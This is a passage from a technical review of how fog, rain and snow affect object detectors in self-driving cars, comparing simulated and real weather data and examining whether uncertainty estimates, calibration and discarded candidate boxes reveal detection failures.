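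The type of simulation also matters. Training with simulated fog lowered PV-RCNN's score in heavy snow to 38.2. Training with *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)* (2021), an earlier simulation of several kinds of weather, gave 39.2, slightly less than training without simulation. However, *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (2021) reports that simulated fog improved several detectors on recordings of real dense fog.

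Results for cameras are less encouraging. Mohamed and Huang trained the detector Faster R-CNN on about 270,000 clear images from Waymo's public data set, and on copies with simulated fog. They tested it on other Waymo images with simulated fog (visibility 150 m) and on 1,140 photographs of real fog:

| Training images | mAP in simulated fog | mAP in real fog |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.264 | 0.065 |
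| Simulated fog, 150 m visibility | 0.319 | 0.063 |
| Simulated fog, 50 to 300 m visibility | 0.319 | 0.059 |

The detectors trained on fog scored 21% higher than the one trained on clear images in simulated fog, but 4% to 10% lower in real fog. Relying on the simulated test alone would therefore have meant choosing a worse detector for real fog. All the scores in real fog were very low, partly because the photographs came from a different region and camera, so the fog simulation is not the only possible reason for the reversal. In Multifog KITTI, training on simulated fog also did not improve the score in real fog, which was 0.060 with or without it.

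Simulated fog was more useful as preparation for training on real fog. A detector trained only on real fog scored 0.255. Detectors trained first on simulated fog scored between 0.236 and 0.249 at the usual learning rate, which sets how strongly the network changes at each training step, and between 0.257 and 0.267 at ten times that rate. The comparison is slightly uneven because the detector trained only on real fog kept the usual rate. The highest score came from Multifog KITTI, which people had found less realistic, so human judgement of realism seems to be a poor guide to what helps a detector.

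### Measurements in fog chambers and rain halls

Researchers can check a simulation directly by recording artificial fog or rain with real sensors. *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes a chamber in Clermont-Ferrand, France, that produces fog with mean droplet diameters of 2 or 6 micrometres and holds it at a chosen visibility. The chamber is 30 m long, 5.5 m wide and 2 m high, so researchers cannot use it to test how well a detector recognises a car 80 m away.

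*SynFog* (2024) compares photographs taken in a small indoor fog chamber with simulated images of the same scene, pixel by pixel. The simulation, built in 3D graphics software, reproduced the chamber's lighting, objects, camera and measured fog density. As the fog thickened, colours changed in the same way in the simulated images as in the photographs. This is good evidence that the simulated optics are realistic, but it doesn't guarantee that a detector will miss the same objects in both.

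Weihmayr, Sezgin and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection*, recorded a pedestrian dummy with lidar and radar at eight distances from 3 to 44 m in a German test hall, in rain of 16 and 98 mm per hour and in fog with a visibility of 20 and 6 m. They predicted the maximum detection range from the physics of attenuation, but less accurately than with a model they had corrected using some of the measurements, because the physical model leaves out effects such as drops on the sensor and changes in how strongly the pedestrian reflects. Engineers would therefore still need some real measurements for a new sensor before they could trust the simulated range.

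Drops on a camera can considerably reduce detection accuracy. In *Worsening Perception* (2021), a camera detector's mAP was 0.793 on real images in good weather and 0.587 on images with heavy droplets. A simulation that only adds fog or rain to the air would miss this effect.

Artificial rain also needs checking. Xia and colleagues cite measurements at two European facilities, in mm per hour:

| Facility | Rain setting | Measured rain |
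|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA, Germany | 10 / 25 / 50 | 8.7 / 17.4 / 31.2 |
| PAVIN, France | 17 / 50 / 101 / 175 | 19 / 39 / 83 / 139 |

At the highest CARISSMA setting listed here, the rain was 38% weaker than intended. Simulated rain can also vary within a few metres. In a test area of 2.4 by 7.2 m, Xia and colleagues found that the rain along one path corresponded to real rain of 11.5 mm per hour, and along another to 8.3 mm per hour. They also describe an experiment in which a target lost lidar points as the rain got heavier, but regained some at the highest setting. The experimenters attributed the recovery to a change of nozzles, which altered the size and spread of the drops.

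### Clear and snowy drives on the same roads

Tang and colleagues compared weather on public roads as fairly as they could. They paired each snowy CADC drive with a clear drive that the same test vehicle had recorded in the same period, where possible on the same road. For 21 of the 74 drives they found no close match and chose a similar place instead. They then trained a lidar detector to find cars, using different versions of the data:

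| Training data | Average precision on snowy drives | Average precision on clear drives |
|---|---|---|
| Clear drives | 64.2 | 73.5 |
| Snowy drives | 67.4 | 69.2 |
| Snowy drives after LiSnowNet had filtered them | 64.9 | 68.8 |

The detector trained on clear drives scored about 9 points lower in snow. Training on snowy drives recovered about 3 of these points. Tang and colleagues conclude that snow causes both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

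The filtered drives are a kind of simulated clear weather, made by deleting the snowflakes without restoring what they hid. If the drives were realistic, a detector trained on them should score about 73.5 on real clear drives. It scored 68.8, almost the same as a detector trained on the unfiltered snowy drives.

The reverse experiment would be more useful for testing. Researchers would add simulated snow to the clear drives and check whether the detector misses about as many cars as on the matching snowy drives. Tang and colleagues left this for later because the available snowfall simulations didn't suit their lidar and would have needed careful adjustment. *S2R-Bench* (2025) contains real and simulated sensor disturbances in snow and fog for such comparisons.

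### Better detection in heavier snow

A simulation of falling snow normally predicts that detection gets steadily worse as snowfall increases. This matches the results on the Seeing Through Fog recordings of real drives, where all seven of Hahner's detectors, when trained on clear weather, scored lower in light snow than in clear weather and lower still in heavy snow. But Yang and Bos found the opposite trend in two other sets of real drives.

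The researchers tested five lidar detectors, trained on clear-weather data, on two datasets. The first, their own WADS-3D, was recorded in Michigan's Upper Peninsula and has 4,100 labelled frames with 30,104 cars. The second, CADC, was recorded with a lidar that has 32 laser channels instead of 64, so they first retrained the detectors on half of its data, with the snow filtered out, and tested them on the unfiltered other half.

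Yang and Bos measured snowfall by counting the points in each frame that two snow filters identified as snow. The counts ranged from 764 to 19,386 in WADS-3D and from 142 to 4,447 in CADC. They sorted the frames into bins by snowfall, with a similar number of cars in each bin. On WADS-3D, the average precision of all five detectors rose as snowfall increased. On CADC, it fluctuated more but also tended to rise. In both sets, it rose mainly because the detectors missed fewer cars.

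Yang and Bos then removed the snow points and ran the detectors again. This raised average precision on WADS-3D by an average of 6.72%, so the snow points had been reducing accuracy there. On CADC it made almost no difference. After filtering, scores on both datasets still rose from lighter to heavier snow, so something other than the snow in the air must have made the cars in the heavier bins easier to detect.

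Of the properties of cars and their surroundings examined on WADS-3D, the number of lidar points on a car and its distance best predicted whether a detector would find it. Together they accounted for about 40% to 50% of the importance in a statistical model of hits and misses, while snowfall accounted for less than 3%. Distance did not change significantly with snowfall, but the average number of points per car rose with it (correlation 0.82 across the bins). On CADC, the number of points (correlation 0.73) and their intensity (0.69) both rose with snowfall.

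An invented example shows how such a difference can hide the harm that snow does:

| | Light snow | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|
| Recall for cars with few points | 50% | 45% |
| Recall for cars with many points | 90% | 88% |
| Share of cars with many points | 50% | 80% |
| Recall for all cars | 70% | 79% |

Heavy snow lowers recall for both easy and hard cars, but total recall rises by 9 percentage points because a larger share of the cars are easy to detect.

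Yang and Bos suspect that snow had built up on the cars. A layer of snow makes a car slightly larger and scatters laser light in all directions, whereas smooth paint can reflect the light away from the sensor. They found both effects in a separate study of clean and snow-covered vehicles. This explanation remains a hypothesis for the recorded drives, since it requires the cars in the heavier-snowfall bins to have carried more snow.

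Yang and Bos suggest that snow may also have smoothed out the background, or that flakes close to a car may have been counted as part of the car. Annotators may also have overlooked cars with very few points in heavy snow, which would leave mostly easy cars in the test. The CADC+ comparison is another reason for caution, because Tang and colleagues found almost the same distribution of points per labelled object in snowy and clear drives. If settled snow added many points, the difference might be clearer, although falling snow could have removed some, and parked cars may have been snow-covered on the clear winter days too.

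These results create a problem for both kinds of test. A simulation that adds falling snow to clean cars measures the effect of the flakes but leaves out any effect of snow on the cars. Real recordings include both, but sorting them by snowfall doesn't separate the effect of the weather from differences between the cars. An uncertainty estimate could fall in heavier snow only because the cars in those frames have more lidar points. A fairer test would compare cars with similar numbers of points at similar distances. It would also have to include pedestrians, because Yang and Bos studied only cars and don't yet know whether smaller objects behave the same way.

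### Searching for failures in simulated rain

Even if a simulation cannot provide a reliable failure rate, it can help engineers find weaknesses. In *How Do We Fail?* (2022), Delecki, Itkina and colleagues took 123 clear-weather, 20-second scenes from nuScenes and searched for simulated rain that would make a lidar perception system fail. The system consisted of a detector, a tracker that follows each object over time, and a network that predicts where vehicles will go. The rain simulator, LISA, deleted some lidar points, shifted others and added reflections from drops.

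At every time step, the search chooses a rain rate and a random seed, which determines how the rain changes the scan. LISA's formulas give the probability p of that change. The search looks for the most probable sequence that ends in a failure, which is the one with the largest sum of log p over the time steps. It makes up to 2,000 attempts per scene and concentrates on choices that have worked well.

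Delecki and colleagues counted a failure when the tracker lost a vehicle or placed it more than 2 m from its true position, or when even the best of the five most confident predicted paths ended more than 15 m from where the vehicle actually went. They ignored failures that also occurred without rain. These are the shares of scenes in which they found at least one failure:

| Search method | Rain of 5 to 15 mm per hour | Rain of 20 to 40 mm per hour |
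|---|---|---|
| Random | 22.1% | 25.1% |
| Guided | 31.7% | 51.2% |

These were all tracking failures. When Delecki and colleagues searched only for wrong predictions in the lighter rain, the guided search found them in 29.3% of scenes and the random search in 21.9%. In one case, a car beside the test vehicle was accelerating straight ahead, but in the simulated rain the system predicted that the car would cut in. That error might have made a self-driving car brake hard for no reason.

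The 51.2% figure is the share of scenes in which the search found a failure in heavy rain, not the share of drives that fail. If each simulated drive had only a 1 in 2,000 chance of failure, a random search with 2,000 attempts would still find a failure in 63% of scenes. "Probable" also means probable under LISA's model of rain, which its developers compared with a real rainy scene only by eye. A failure may still exist in a scene where the search finds none.

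The search does provide a specific case to investigate. In a simpler experiment without a rain model, Delecki and colleagues used the search to delete lidar points from a single turning car. Removing 15 points at one moment turned the detected heading by almost 180 degrees, and the system then predicted that the car would drive the opposite way. Engineers can try to correct such a weakness and look for the same error in recordings of real rain.

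## Does a detector's uncertainty rise when weather makes it wrong?

Delecki and colleagues could recognise failures in simulated rain because their recordings included the true position of every vehicle. A car on the road doesn't have this information, so it can only detect failures from what it computes while driving. Uncertainty estimates use the detector's own outputs, for example how evenly it spreads its scores over the classes, or how far a box moves when the network changes slightly. To be useful in bad weather, an estimate must be higher for wrong boxes than for correct ones, and it must rise early enough for the car to slow down.

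### Entropy of the class scores

A detector can give each box a score for every class. Entropy measures how evenly it distributes these scores:

H = −Σₗ pₗ log₂ pₗ

Here pₗ is the score for class l, scaled so that the scores add up to 1. If a box has scores of 0.90 for "car", 0.05 for "truck" and 0.05 for "pedestrian", its entropy is 0.57. Scores of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 give 1.57, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three classes.

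Entropy adds almost no run time because the detector has already computed the scores. It mainly reflects aleatoric uncertainty, for instance when fog blurs the features that distinguish a van from a truck. It is less reliable for epistemic uncertainty, because a network can give a high score to a shape unlike anything in its training data. Entropy also doesn't measure errors in position, so a box can have a score of 0.99 for "car" and be two metres away from the car.

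### Predicted error margins

For errors in position, engineers can add a variance head, a set of extra outputs that predict how far each box coordinate is likely to be off. The network then outputs both a coordinate μ and a variance σ². A common training loss is:

loss = (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

Suppose the predicted edge of a box is 10 pixels from its true position. The loss is 13.2 if the network predicts a standard deviation σ of 2 pixels, 2.8 for 10 pixels and 3.9 for 50 pixels. It is lowest when σ equals the actual error and rises when σ is too small or too large. The network must predict σ without knowing the true position, so it learns to predict a larger σ for the kinds of objects that had large errors in training, such as distant or blurred ones. The predicted σ is an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty.

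A detector's 95% interval for an object's position should contain the true position in 95% of cases, but Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Can We Trust You?*, found that a lidar detector's predicted intervals did not match its actual errors. They reduced the mismatch considerably with three correction methods. A detector trained only in clear weather has a further problem in snow, because its training data contain no examples of how large its errors become there.

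### Comparing several networks

Engineers estimate epistemic uncertainty by comparing the outputs of several slightly different networks. The outputs should be similar where the training data clearly determine the answer, but they may differ widely for an unfamiliar object.

Monte Carlo dropout creates such variants from a single network. Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off a small share of the network's internal signals. Engineers leave it on during driving and run the network T times on the same image. The variance of a coordinate is then:

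variance = (1/T) × Σₜ (μₜ − μ̄)²

Here μₜ is the coordinate from run t and μ̄ is the average over all runs. Suppose five runs place the right edge of a car at 400, 402, 398, 401 and 399 pixels. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 1.4 pixels. For a car under thick snow, the runs might give 400, 425, 380, 410 and 385, with a standard deviation of 16.4 pixels.

An ensemble consists of several separately trained detectors, and the spread of their outputs serves as the uncertainty estimate. This spread doesn't perfectly isolate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the detectors have learned. Detectors can also disagree about a faint shape in fog because the image contains too little information. And if none of them had snow-covered cars in its training data, they may all make the same mistake and show no disagreement.

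Dropout slows detection because it runs the network several times on each image. *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection* (Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues, 2024) reports times for EfficientDet-D0, a small camera detector, on a workstation graphics card. The standard detector took 35 milliseconds per image, the version with a variance head took 32, and the version with ten dropout runs took 190. The variance head saved time only because the graphics card processed the larger output more efficiently. At 30 mph, a car travels about 2 m during the 155 milliseconds that dropout adds.

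Dropout lowered average precision from 72.8 to 70.9 on KITTI, a set of German daytime drives, and raised it from 24.7 to 25.6 on the more varied BDD100K images. An ensemble of five detectors needs about five times the computation of one, although several processors can run the detectors at the same time.

### An ensemble of five

Suppose five detectors look for a stop sign, and the car sets any score below 0.20 to zero. The mean score μ and the standard deviation σ are:

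μ = (1/5) × Σₘ pₘ

σ = √[(1/5) × Σₘ (pₘ − μ)²]

Here pₘ is the score from detector m. These are invented scores for five situations:

| Situation | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign in clear air | 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.94, 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Sign in light fog | 0.85, 0.70, 0.40, 0, 0 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Sign in thicker fog | 0.25, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Sign in dense fog | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
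| No sign | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The standard deviation is highest in light fog, where some detectors find the sign and others miss it. It falls again as the fog thickens. In dense fog all five detectors miss the sign, and the result is the same as for a road without one.

The standard deviation of the five detectors' scores can be at most twice their mean, a limit it reaches when one detector gives a nonzero score and the other four give zero. If the mean score is 0.02, the standard deviation cannot exceed 0.04. A low standard deviation is therefore reassuring only when the mean is high.

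### Approaching a stop sign

Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested an ensemble of this kind in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*. They combined YOLOv8, YOLOv9, two versions of DETR and the faster RT-DETR, all trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Because ensembles usually consist of identical networks trained from different random starting points, the researchers treat the standard deviation of this mixed ensemble as a rough substitute for the detectors' unknown uncertainties.

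In each run, a simulated car drove towards a stop sign at a constant 30 mph in CARLA, a driving simulator with simplified weather effects. The first set of runs covered every combination of three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of occlusion (3⁵ × 4 = 972 runs). A second set of 1,056 runs added more extreme weather and more ways to hide or alter the sign.

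Whether the ensemble detects the sign in time depends on the stopping distance:

stopping distance = s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

The speed s is in km/h, the reaction time r in seconds, and f is the friction between tyres and road. The result is in metres. At 30 mph (48.3 km/h) with a one-second reaction time, the distances are:

| Road | Friction | Reaction distance | Braking distance | Stopping distance |
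|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.75 | 13.4 m | 12.4 m | 25.8 m |
| Wet asphalt | 0.25 | 13.4 m | 37.3 m | 50.7 m |

Vassilev and colleagues consider the ensemble's performance safe if the mean score reaches 0.75 before the car is within the stopping distance and stays at or above 0.75 after that. They used the dry-road stopping distance of 25.55 m in all simulated runs, including those with rain. On a wet road, a car that recognised the sign at 30 m would pass this test but could not stop in time.

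In clear weather with an unobstructed sign, the mean score rose above 0.75 well before the car was 25.55 m from the sign, and the standard deviation shrank as the car got closer. Fog and a low sun had the largest effects of the weather settings. As fog density rose from 0% to 67% of CARLA's maximum, YOLOv8's average score fell at all four degrees of occlusion. The standard deviation of its scores was highest in dense fog at night, but that result covers one detector and is only weak evidence that the five detectors disagree more in fog.

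Vassilev and colleagues describe several failures in detail:

| Weather | Obstacle or change to the sign | Mean score at 25.55 m | Distance at which the mean reached 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, day | Ambulance in front | About 0 | Under 13.55 m |
| Rain, night | Ambulance in front | About 0 | About 12.5 m |
| Rain, day | Ambulance in front | 0.05 | 11 to 12 m |
| Rain and 33% fog, night | Ambulance in front | About 0 | 11 to 12 m |
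| Heavy rain and 57% fog, low sun | Tree in front | 0.70 | 19.55 m briefly, about 8 m lastingly |
| 71% fog, low sun | Altered colours and texture | 0.02 | 11 to 12 m |

In the four runs with an ambulance, the detectors' disagreement became large only between about 25 m and 10 m from the sign, too late for a comfortable stop. A car that first recognises the sign at 12 m and needs a second to react passes the sign before it starts to brake. The standard deviation of their scores could hardly have risen sooner, because the mean score was close to zero. It rose as some detectors began to find the sign, when they were already recovering from the failure, so it came too late to warn of it.

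In the run with the tree, by contrast, the detectors disagreed strongly from far away, and the mean score was 0.70 at the stopping distance. A car could have slowed down in response. After the car passed that point, the score briefly exceeded 0.75 and then fell, so a system that relied only on the latest score might have started braking and then released the brakes.

Vassilev and colleagues report strong disagreement over almost the whole approach to the altered sign in fog. But they also report mean scores of about 0.02 from about 44 m to 25.55 m, and five scores with that mean cannot have a standard deviation above about 0.04. Any strong disagreement must have occurred where the mean was higher.

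These cases provide little evidence about the effect of fog alone, because all the foggy ones also involve a hidden or altered sign, and the ambulance delayed detection almost as much in clear weather as in fog and rain at night. They are also selected examples, so judging whether disagreement is a useful warning would require knowing how often it was high at the stopping distance in both failed and successful runs.

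The NIST team also made two drives in a real car while a person partly hid the sign. The description of these drives mentions no bad weather. At 10 mph, the mean score was above 0.75 from 28 m to 12 m, then fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 at 10 m. The standard deviation rose sharply at the same time, so here the disagreement did flag a failure, but only as it happened. The score recovered at about 7 m, just before the stopping distance of 6 m.

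At 25 mph, the mean score and standard deviation both stayed at about zero from 39 m to the stopping distance of 19 m. The mean did not reach 0.75 until about 13 m. Vassilev and colleagues call this a "systemic failure" and treat a low standard deviation combined with a low mean as a critical indicator of it. That works in an experiment where a road sign is known to be present, but on an ordinary road the same two values usually mean that there is no sign.

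### Discarding doubtful boxes

Uncertainty estimates can be more helpful for the boxes a detector does report. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues used them to recognise false detections. For each box, they computed a weighted sum of the entropy of its class scores and the predicted error margin of its position, with the margin divided by the size of the box. They discarded every box whose sum exceeded a limit.

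An engineer sets the limit by deciding how many correct boxes it is acceptable to lose. With a loss of 5%, the method removed about 38% of false detections on BDD100K, 72% on KITTI and 45% on CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes. The headline gain of 36% to 60% more failures recognised than with conventional approaches appears to be in percentage points, since the unprocessed estimates removed at most 2% of false detections on BDD100K and 15% on KITTI.

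Whether this helps depends on how many false detections there are to begin with. On KITTI, the detector produced about 2 false boxes for every 100 correct ones, and on BDD100K about 31. For every 1,000 correct boxes, the effect is roughly:

| | KITTI | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|
| False boxes before | 20 | 310 |
| False boxes removed | 14 | 118 |
| Correct boxes removed | 50 | 50 |

On KITTI, the method would remove more than three correct boxes for each false one. The ratio looks better on BDD100K, but the 50 correct boxes removed still become missed objects. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues show that discarding boxes can never raise recall, because it adds no new ones. Keeping 98% of correct boxes instead of 95% also roughly halves the number of false detections removed.

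The paper begins with the problem of detectors missing objects in bad weather, but its measure of failure recognition counts only false boxes and leaves out objects that never had a box. A box may also count as false when it marks a real pedestrian but is too far out of position. Deleting that box may remove the car's only sign of the pedestrian, so it would probably be safer to keep the box, treat its position as doubtful and slow down.

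Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues let an optimiser choose the weights for the sum. Surprisingly, it gave the epistemic position uncertainty, estimated with Monte Carlo dropout, a weight of zero on BDD100K and CODA and only 0.03 on KITTI. The researchers suspect that false detections come mainly from noisy images and less from a lack of training images. If so, a car could do without the slow dropout runs.

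That conclusion may not hold for a detector that has not been trained on snow. BDD100K contains various kinds of weather, so this detector had already trained on some of them. In CADC+, Tang and colleagues' comparison of snowy and clear drives, training on snowy drives recovered about a third of the accuracy lost in snow, so epistemic uncertainty did matter there. Tang and colleagues measured only accuracy, so we don't know whether dropout would have detected that uncertainty.

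The BDD100K results also combine all weather types. A filter that removes 38% of false detections overall might remove many more or many fewer in snow. With the same uncertainty limit, it could also discard more than 5% of correct boxes in snow, because snow may make those boxes more uncertain too.

### An uncertainty score for the whole image

A car may need an uncertainty estimate for the whole image as well as for each box. *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) defines a box's uncertainty as 1 minus its confidence score, and averages the three lowest values in the image to get the image's uncertainty. If the three highest confidence scores are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, the image's uncertainty is 0.10. In fog the scores might fall to 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, which would raise it to 0.30.

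The average uses only the three most confident boxes because a detector can output up to 100 boxes for an image with only a few objects. Averaging all of them would mostly reflect the low scores of the extra boxes.

Oksuz and colleagues tested the method on images with artificial fog, blur, noise and other corruptions at three severity levels. For Faster R-CNN on everyday photographs, uncertainty rose with severity, and average precision was lower for images with higher uncertainty. This shows that ordinary confidence scores can indicate when a detector is doing worse, but the test mixed weather with other corruptions and used no real fog or snow.

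The uncertainty depends on the easiest objects in the image. Three nearby cars with high scores give a low uncertainty even if the detector misses a pedestrian behind them. On an empty road, the detector may produce only a few low-scoring boxes, so the uncertainty is high even though the detector has missed nothing. A car that brakes whenever the uncertainty is high might therefore brake on empty roads but not in traffic.

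The method's AUROC of about 0.97 for driving detectors measures how well the uncertainty separates road scenes from images without any road users, such as photographs of animals or house numbers. It doesn't establish whether the uncertainty can distinguish a foggy image in which the detector missed a pedestrian from one in which it didn't.

### Well-calibrated scores in fog

Oksuz and colleagues also compared how calibration and detection changed on driving images. They trained detectors on nuImages, a set of city driving photographs, and tested them on 45,000 BDD100K images and corrupted copies. They measured calibration error by comparing each confidence score with both the share of correct boxes and how closely those boxes fit their objects.

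The total detection error counts missed objects, false detections and badly fitting boxes:

total error = [false detections + missed objects + Σ (1 − fit)] / (false detections + missed objects + correct boxes)

The sum runs over all correct boxes, and the fit ranges from 0 to 1 depending on the IoU. These are the results in percent, after a correction of the confidence scores:

| Detector | Calibration error, original images | Calibration error, corrupted images | Total error, original images | Total error, corrupted images |
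|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 9.5 | 7.2 | 73.1 | 83.0 |
| ATSS | 8.8 | 6.8 | 71.5 | 81.5 |

Both detectors made more errors on corrupted images, but their calibration improved. They could reject the most severely corrupted images. Good calibration therefore doesn't prove that a detector detects objects reliably in the conditions it faces.

Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, found something similar in simulated fog. They trained Deformable DETR, a detection transformer, on clear street photographs from Cityscapes and tested it on other clear Cityscapes photographs, on Foggy Cityscapes, and on images with a mixture of artificial corruptions. They also corrected the scores with isotonic regression, which uses labelled images to learn a rising curve that converts each raw score into a more accurate one. Here, a perfectly calibrated score equals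 the IoU between the box and the real object.

| Error in percent | Clear | Simulated fog | Mixed corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, raw scores | 20.3 | 18.5 | 21.4 |
| Calibration error, corrected scores | 9.0 | 10.0 | 16.4 |
| Total error, raw scores | 57.2 | 69.4 | 80.2 |
| Total error, corrected scores | 56.8 | 69.5 | 80.5 |

The correction also helped in fog, although Kuzucu and colleagues had fitted it to clear images. With the corrected scores, fog raised the calibration error by only 1 point but the total error by almost 13. A hypothetical street with ten cars shows how this can happen. In clear air, the detector finds six cars with an IoU of 0.8 and reports one false box, so the total error is (1 + 4 + 6 × 0.2) / 11 = 56%. In fog, it finds only four, with the same IoU and one false box, and the total error rises to (1 + 6 + 4 × 0.2) / 11 = 71%. The calibration error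 stays the same if the scores of the remaining boxes still match their IoU.

In this example, the whole increase comes from missed cars. The published totals don't show how much of the real increase did.

Corrected scores also become less reliable as the data change more. With mixed corruptions, their calibration error rose from 9.0 to 16.4. In another experiment, on everyday photographs from COCO, Kuzucu and colleagues reduced the usual expected calibration error from 12.8 to 1.3 with a correction fitted to other COCO images. When they fitted the correction to a different collection of photographs, the error was 14.2, higher than with no correction. Engineers who want meaningful scores in snow should therefore check the correction on labelled recordings of snow.

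### Why the remaining boxes can look confident

The confidence threshold can hide part of the weather's effect on a detector's scores. Suppose a detector gives ten cars scores between 0.52 and 0.95 in clear air, with an average of 0.73. Fog lowers every score by 0.20, so the average falls to 0.53. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector discards the four lowest-scoring boxes, and the remaining six average 0.63. The average reported score therefore falls by 0.10, half the actual change. This selection may help explain why the YOLO detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested stayed well calibrated in real fog and snow, although they detected pedestrians less well than in clear weather.

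High uncertainty is a good reason to be careful with a reported box, and a variance head or entropy can estimate uncertainty with little extra computation. But engineers cannot assume that the uncertainty of reported boxes will rise whenever weather makes a detector worse. They need to test this for each detector in real fog and snow, and compare the uncertainty of correct and false boxes within the same weather.

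## Can uncertainty reveal an object the detector never reported?

Better uncertainty estimates for reported boxes can't reveal a pedestrian who has no box. Even if a detector gave every reported box a perfectly calibrated probability of being correct, it might report only two of ten pedestrians on a foggy street, each with a score of 0.95, and those scores would not indicate that the other eight were there.

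The objection is harder to answer if fog makes a street with a pedestrian look exactly like the same street without one. Every calculation on the image then gives the same result in both cases, so no network can use that image to tell whether the pedestrian is there.

Fog rarely hides an object completely, and a detector discards much of what it computes. Kängsepp and Kull (2022), in *Calibrated Perception Uncertainty Across Objects and Regions in Bird's-Eye-View*, point out that a list of detected objects is always incomplete, because a car has limited computing power and must drop unlikely candidates. They argue that path-planning software also needs the probability that an undetected object is ahead. To estimate that probability, a car has to find traces of missed objects in the discarded data, in other images or in another sensor's data.

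### Where a detector loses an object

Miller and colleagues compared the boxes at each step inside two camera detectors with the hand-drawn boxes, and distinguished five causes of missed objects. These are the shares of misses on ExDark, a set of 7,363 photographs taken in poor light, with a confidence threshold of 0.3:

| Cause of the miss | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet | What is left of the object |
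|---|---|---|---|
| No proposed region covers the object | 7.1% | 0.0% | At most a rejected or badly placed region |
| The detector shifts a good region off the object | 2.3% | 0.0% | The original region |
| The classifier scores the object as background | 54.0% | 66.9% | A well-placed box with low scores |
| The classifier chooses the wrong class | 23.0% | 20.4% | A box with the wrong class |
| A badly placed box suppresses a better one | 13.6% | 12.7% | A reported box near the object |

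Wrong classes and suppressed boxes together account for 37% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 33% of RetinaNet's. In these cases the detector usually still reports something at or near the object. If it labels a pedestrian as a cyclist, a benchmark counts the pedestrian as missed, but the car can still brake in response to the detection.

Most of the other objects had a well-placed candidate that scored too low. On images from robots in underground tunnels, this cause accounted for 83% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 95% of RetinaNet's. Miller and colleagues did not test fog or snow, where the proportions may differ again.

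RetinaNet covers the whole image with a dense grid of candidate boxes, so one of them will probably fit a pedestrian even if fog hides that pedestrian completely. A well-placed candidate is therefore evidence of an object only if it scores higher than candidates on an empty road.

### Reading the discarded candidates

The simplest way to use these candidates is to lower the confidence threshold, but Taylor and colleagues found that this can add dozens of false detections per image at night. Miller and colleagues suggest another signal, the "objectness" score that Faster R-CNN computes before it classifies a region. This score estimates whether the region contains an object of any kind. A monitor could warn when a region has high objectness but the detector reports no box there.

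Whenever Faster R-CNN mistook an object for background, its first stage had proposed a suitable region. This is largely true by definition, because Miller and colleagues counted a miss as a background error only if a well-placed box had reached the classifier. Most of the regions that Faster R-CNN proposes contain no object it should report, and the researchers did not build the monitor or measure its false alarms, so its value remains uncertain.

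The candidates a detector discards are probably most useful in moderate fog, which lowers an object's score without hiding the object. A failure predictor, a second network trained to recognise the detector's failures, might pick up fainter traces of an object in the detector's internal signals.

### A probability for every place

Some networks estimate what occupies every part of the scene instead of listing boxes, so they produce an output even where a detector would report nothing. A segmentation network assigns a class to each pixel. A bird's-eye-view network divides a map of the surroundings into cells and gives each a probability of containing an object.

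Kängsepp and Kull used FIERY, a network that turns images from six cameras into a map with cells of 0.5 by 0.5 m. They trained it to find pedestrians in nuScenes and estimated the probability of an undetected pedestrian in an area of 10 by 20 m in front of the car:

1. Remove the cells that belong to detected pedestrians.
2. Add up the probabilities in the remaining cells.
3. Divide the sum by 5, because a pedestrian typically covers five cells.
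4. Correct the result using labelled examples.

The area contains 800 cells. If each has a probability of 0.0001, the estimate for the area before correction is 800 × 0.0001 / 5 = 0.016, or 1.6%. At 0.00001 per cell, it is 0.16%. Tiny errors in the cells' probabilities therefore add up across the area. When Kängsepp and Kull corrected each cell separately, the cells became almost perfectly calibrated, but the calibration error for the whole area rose from 0.011 to 0.069. Correcting the area's probability directly reduced the error to 0.003.

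This result is weaker than it looks because the 4,096 test frames contained only 30 undetected pedestrians in that area, or about one in every 137 frames. A method that gave every frame a 0.7% chance of a missed pedestrian would have a calibration error close to zero without singling out any of the 30. Judging whether the estimate works as a warning would require knowing how much higher it was in the frames with a missed pedestrian than in the others. Kängsepp and Kull also found the estimates too high for safe driving, because the network spread pedestrians over too large an area. They left distribution shift, which would include unfamiliar weather, to future work.

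For segmentation, Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *MUAD*, measured the effect of simulated weather. They trained networks on artificial street images in normal weather, then added fog, rain or snow to the test images. They also included objects that the networks had never seen in training, such as cows and food stands, and checked whether uncertainty was higher on those pixels. These are the results for SegFormer-B0, one of the two networks:

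| | Normal weather | Medium intensity | High intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, dropout | 0.012 | 0.076 | 0.159 |
| Calibration error, ensemble | 0.012 | 0.084 | 0.317 |
| AUROC for unknown objects, dropout | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| AUROC for unknown objects, ensemble | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

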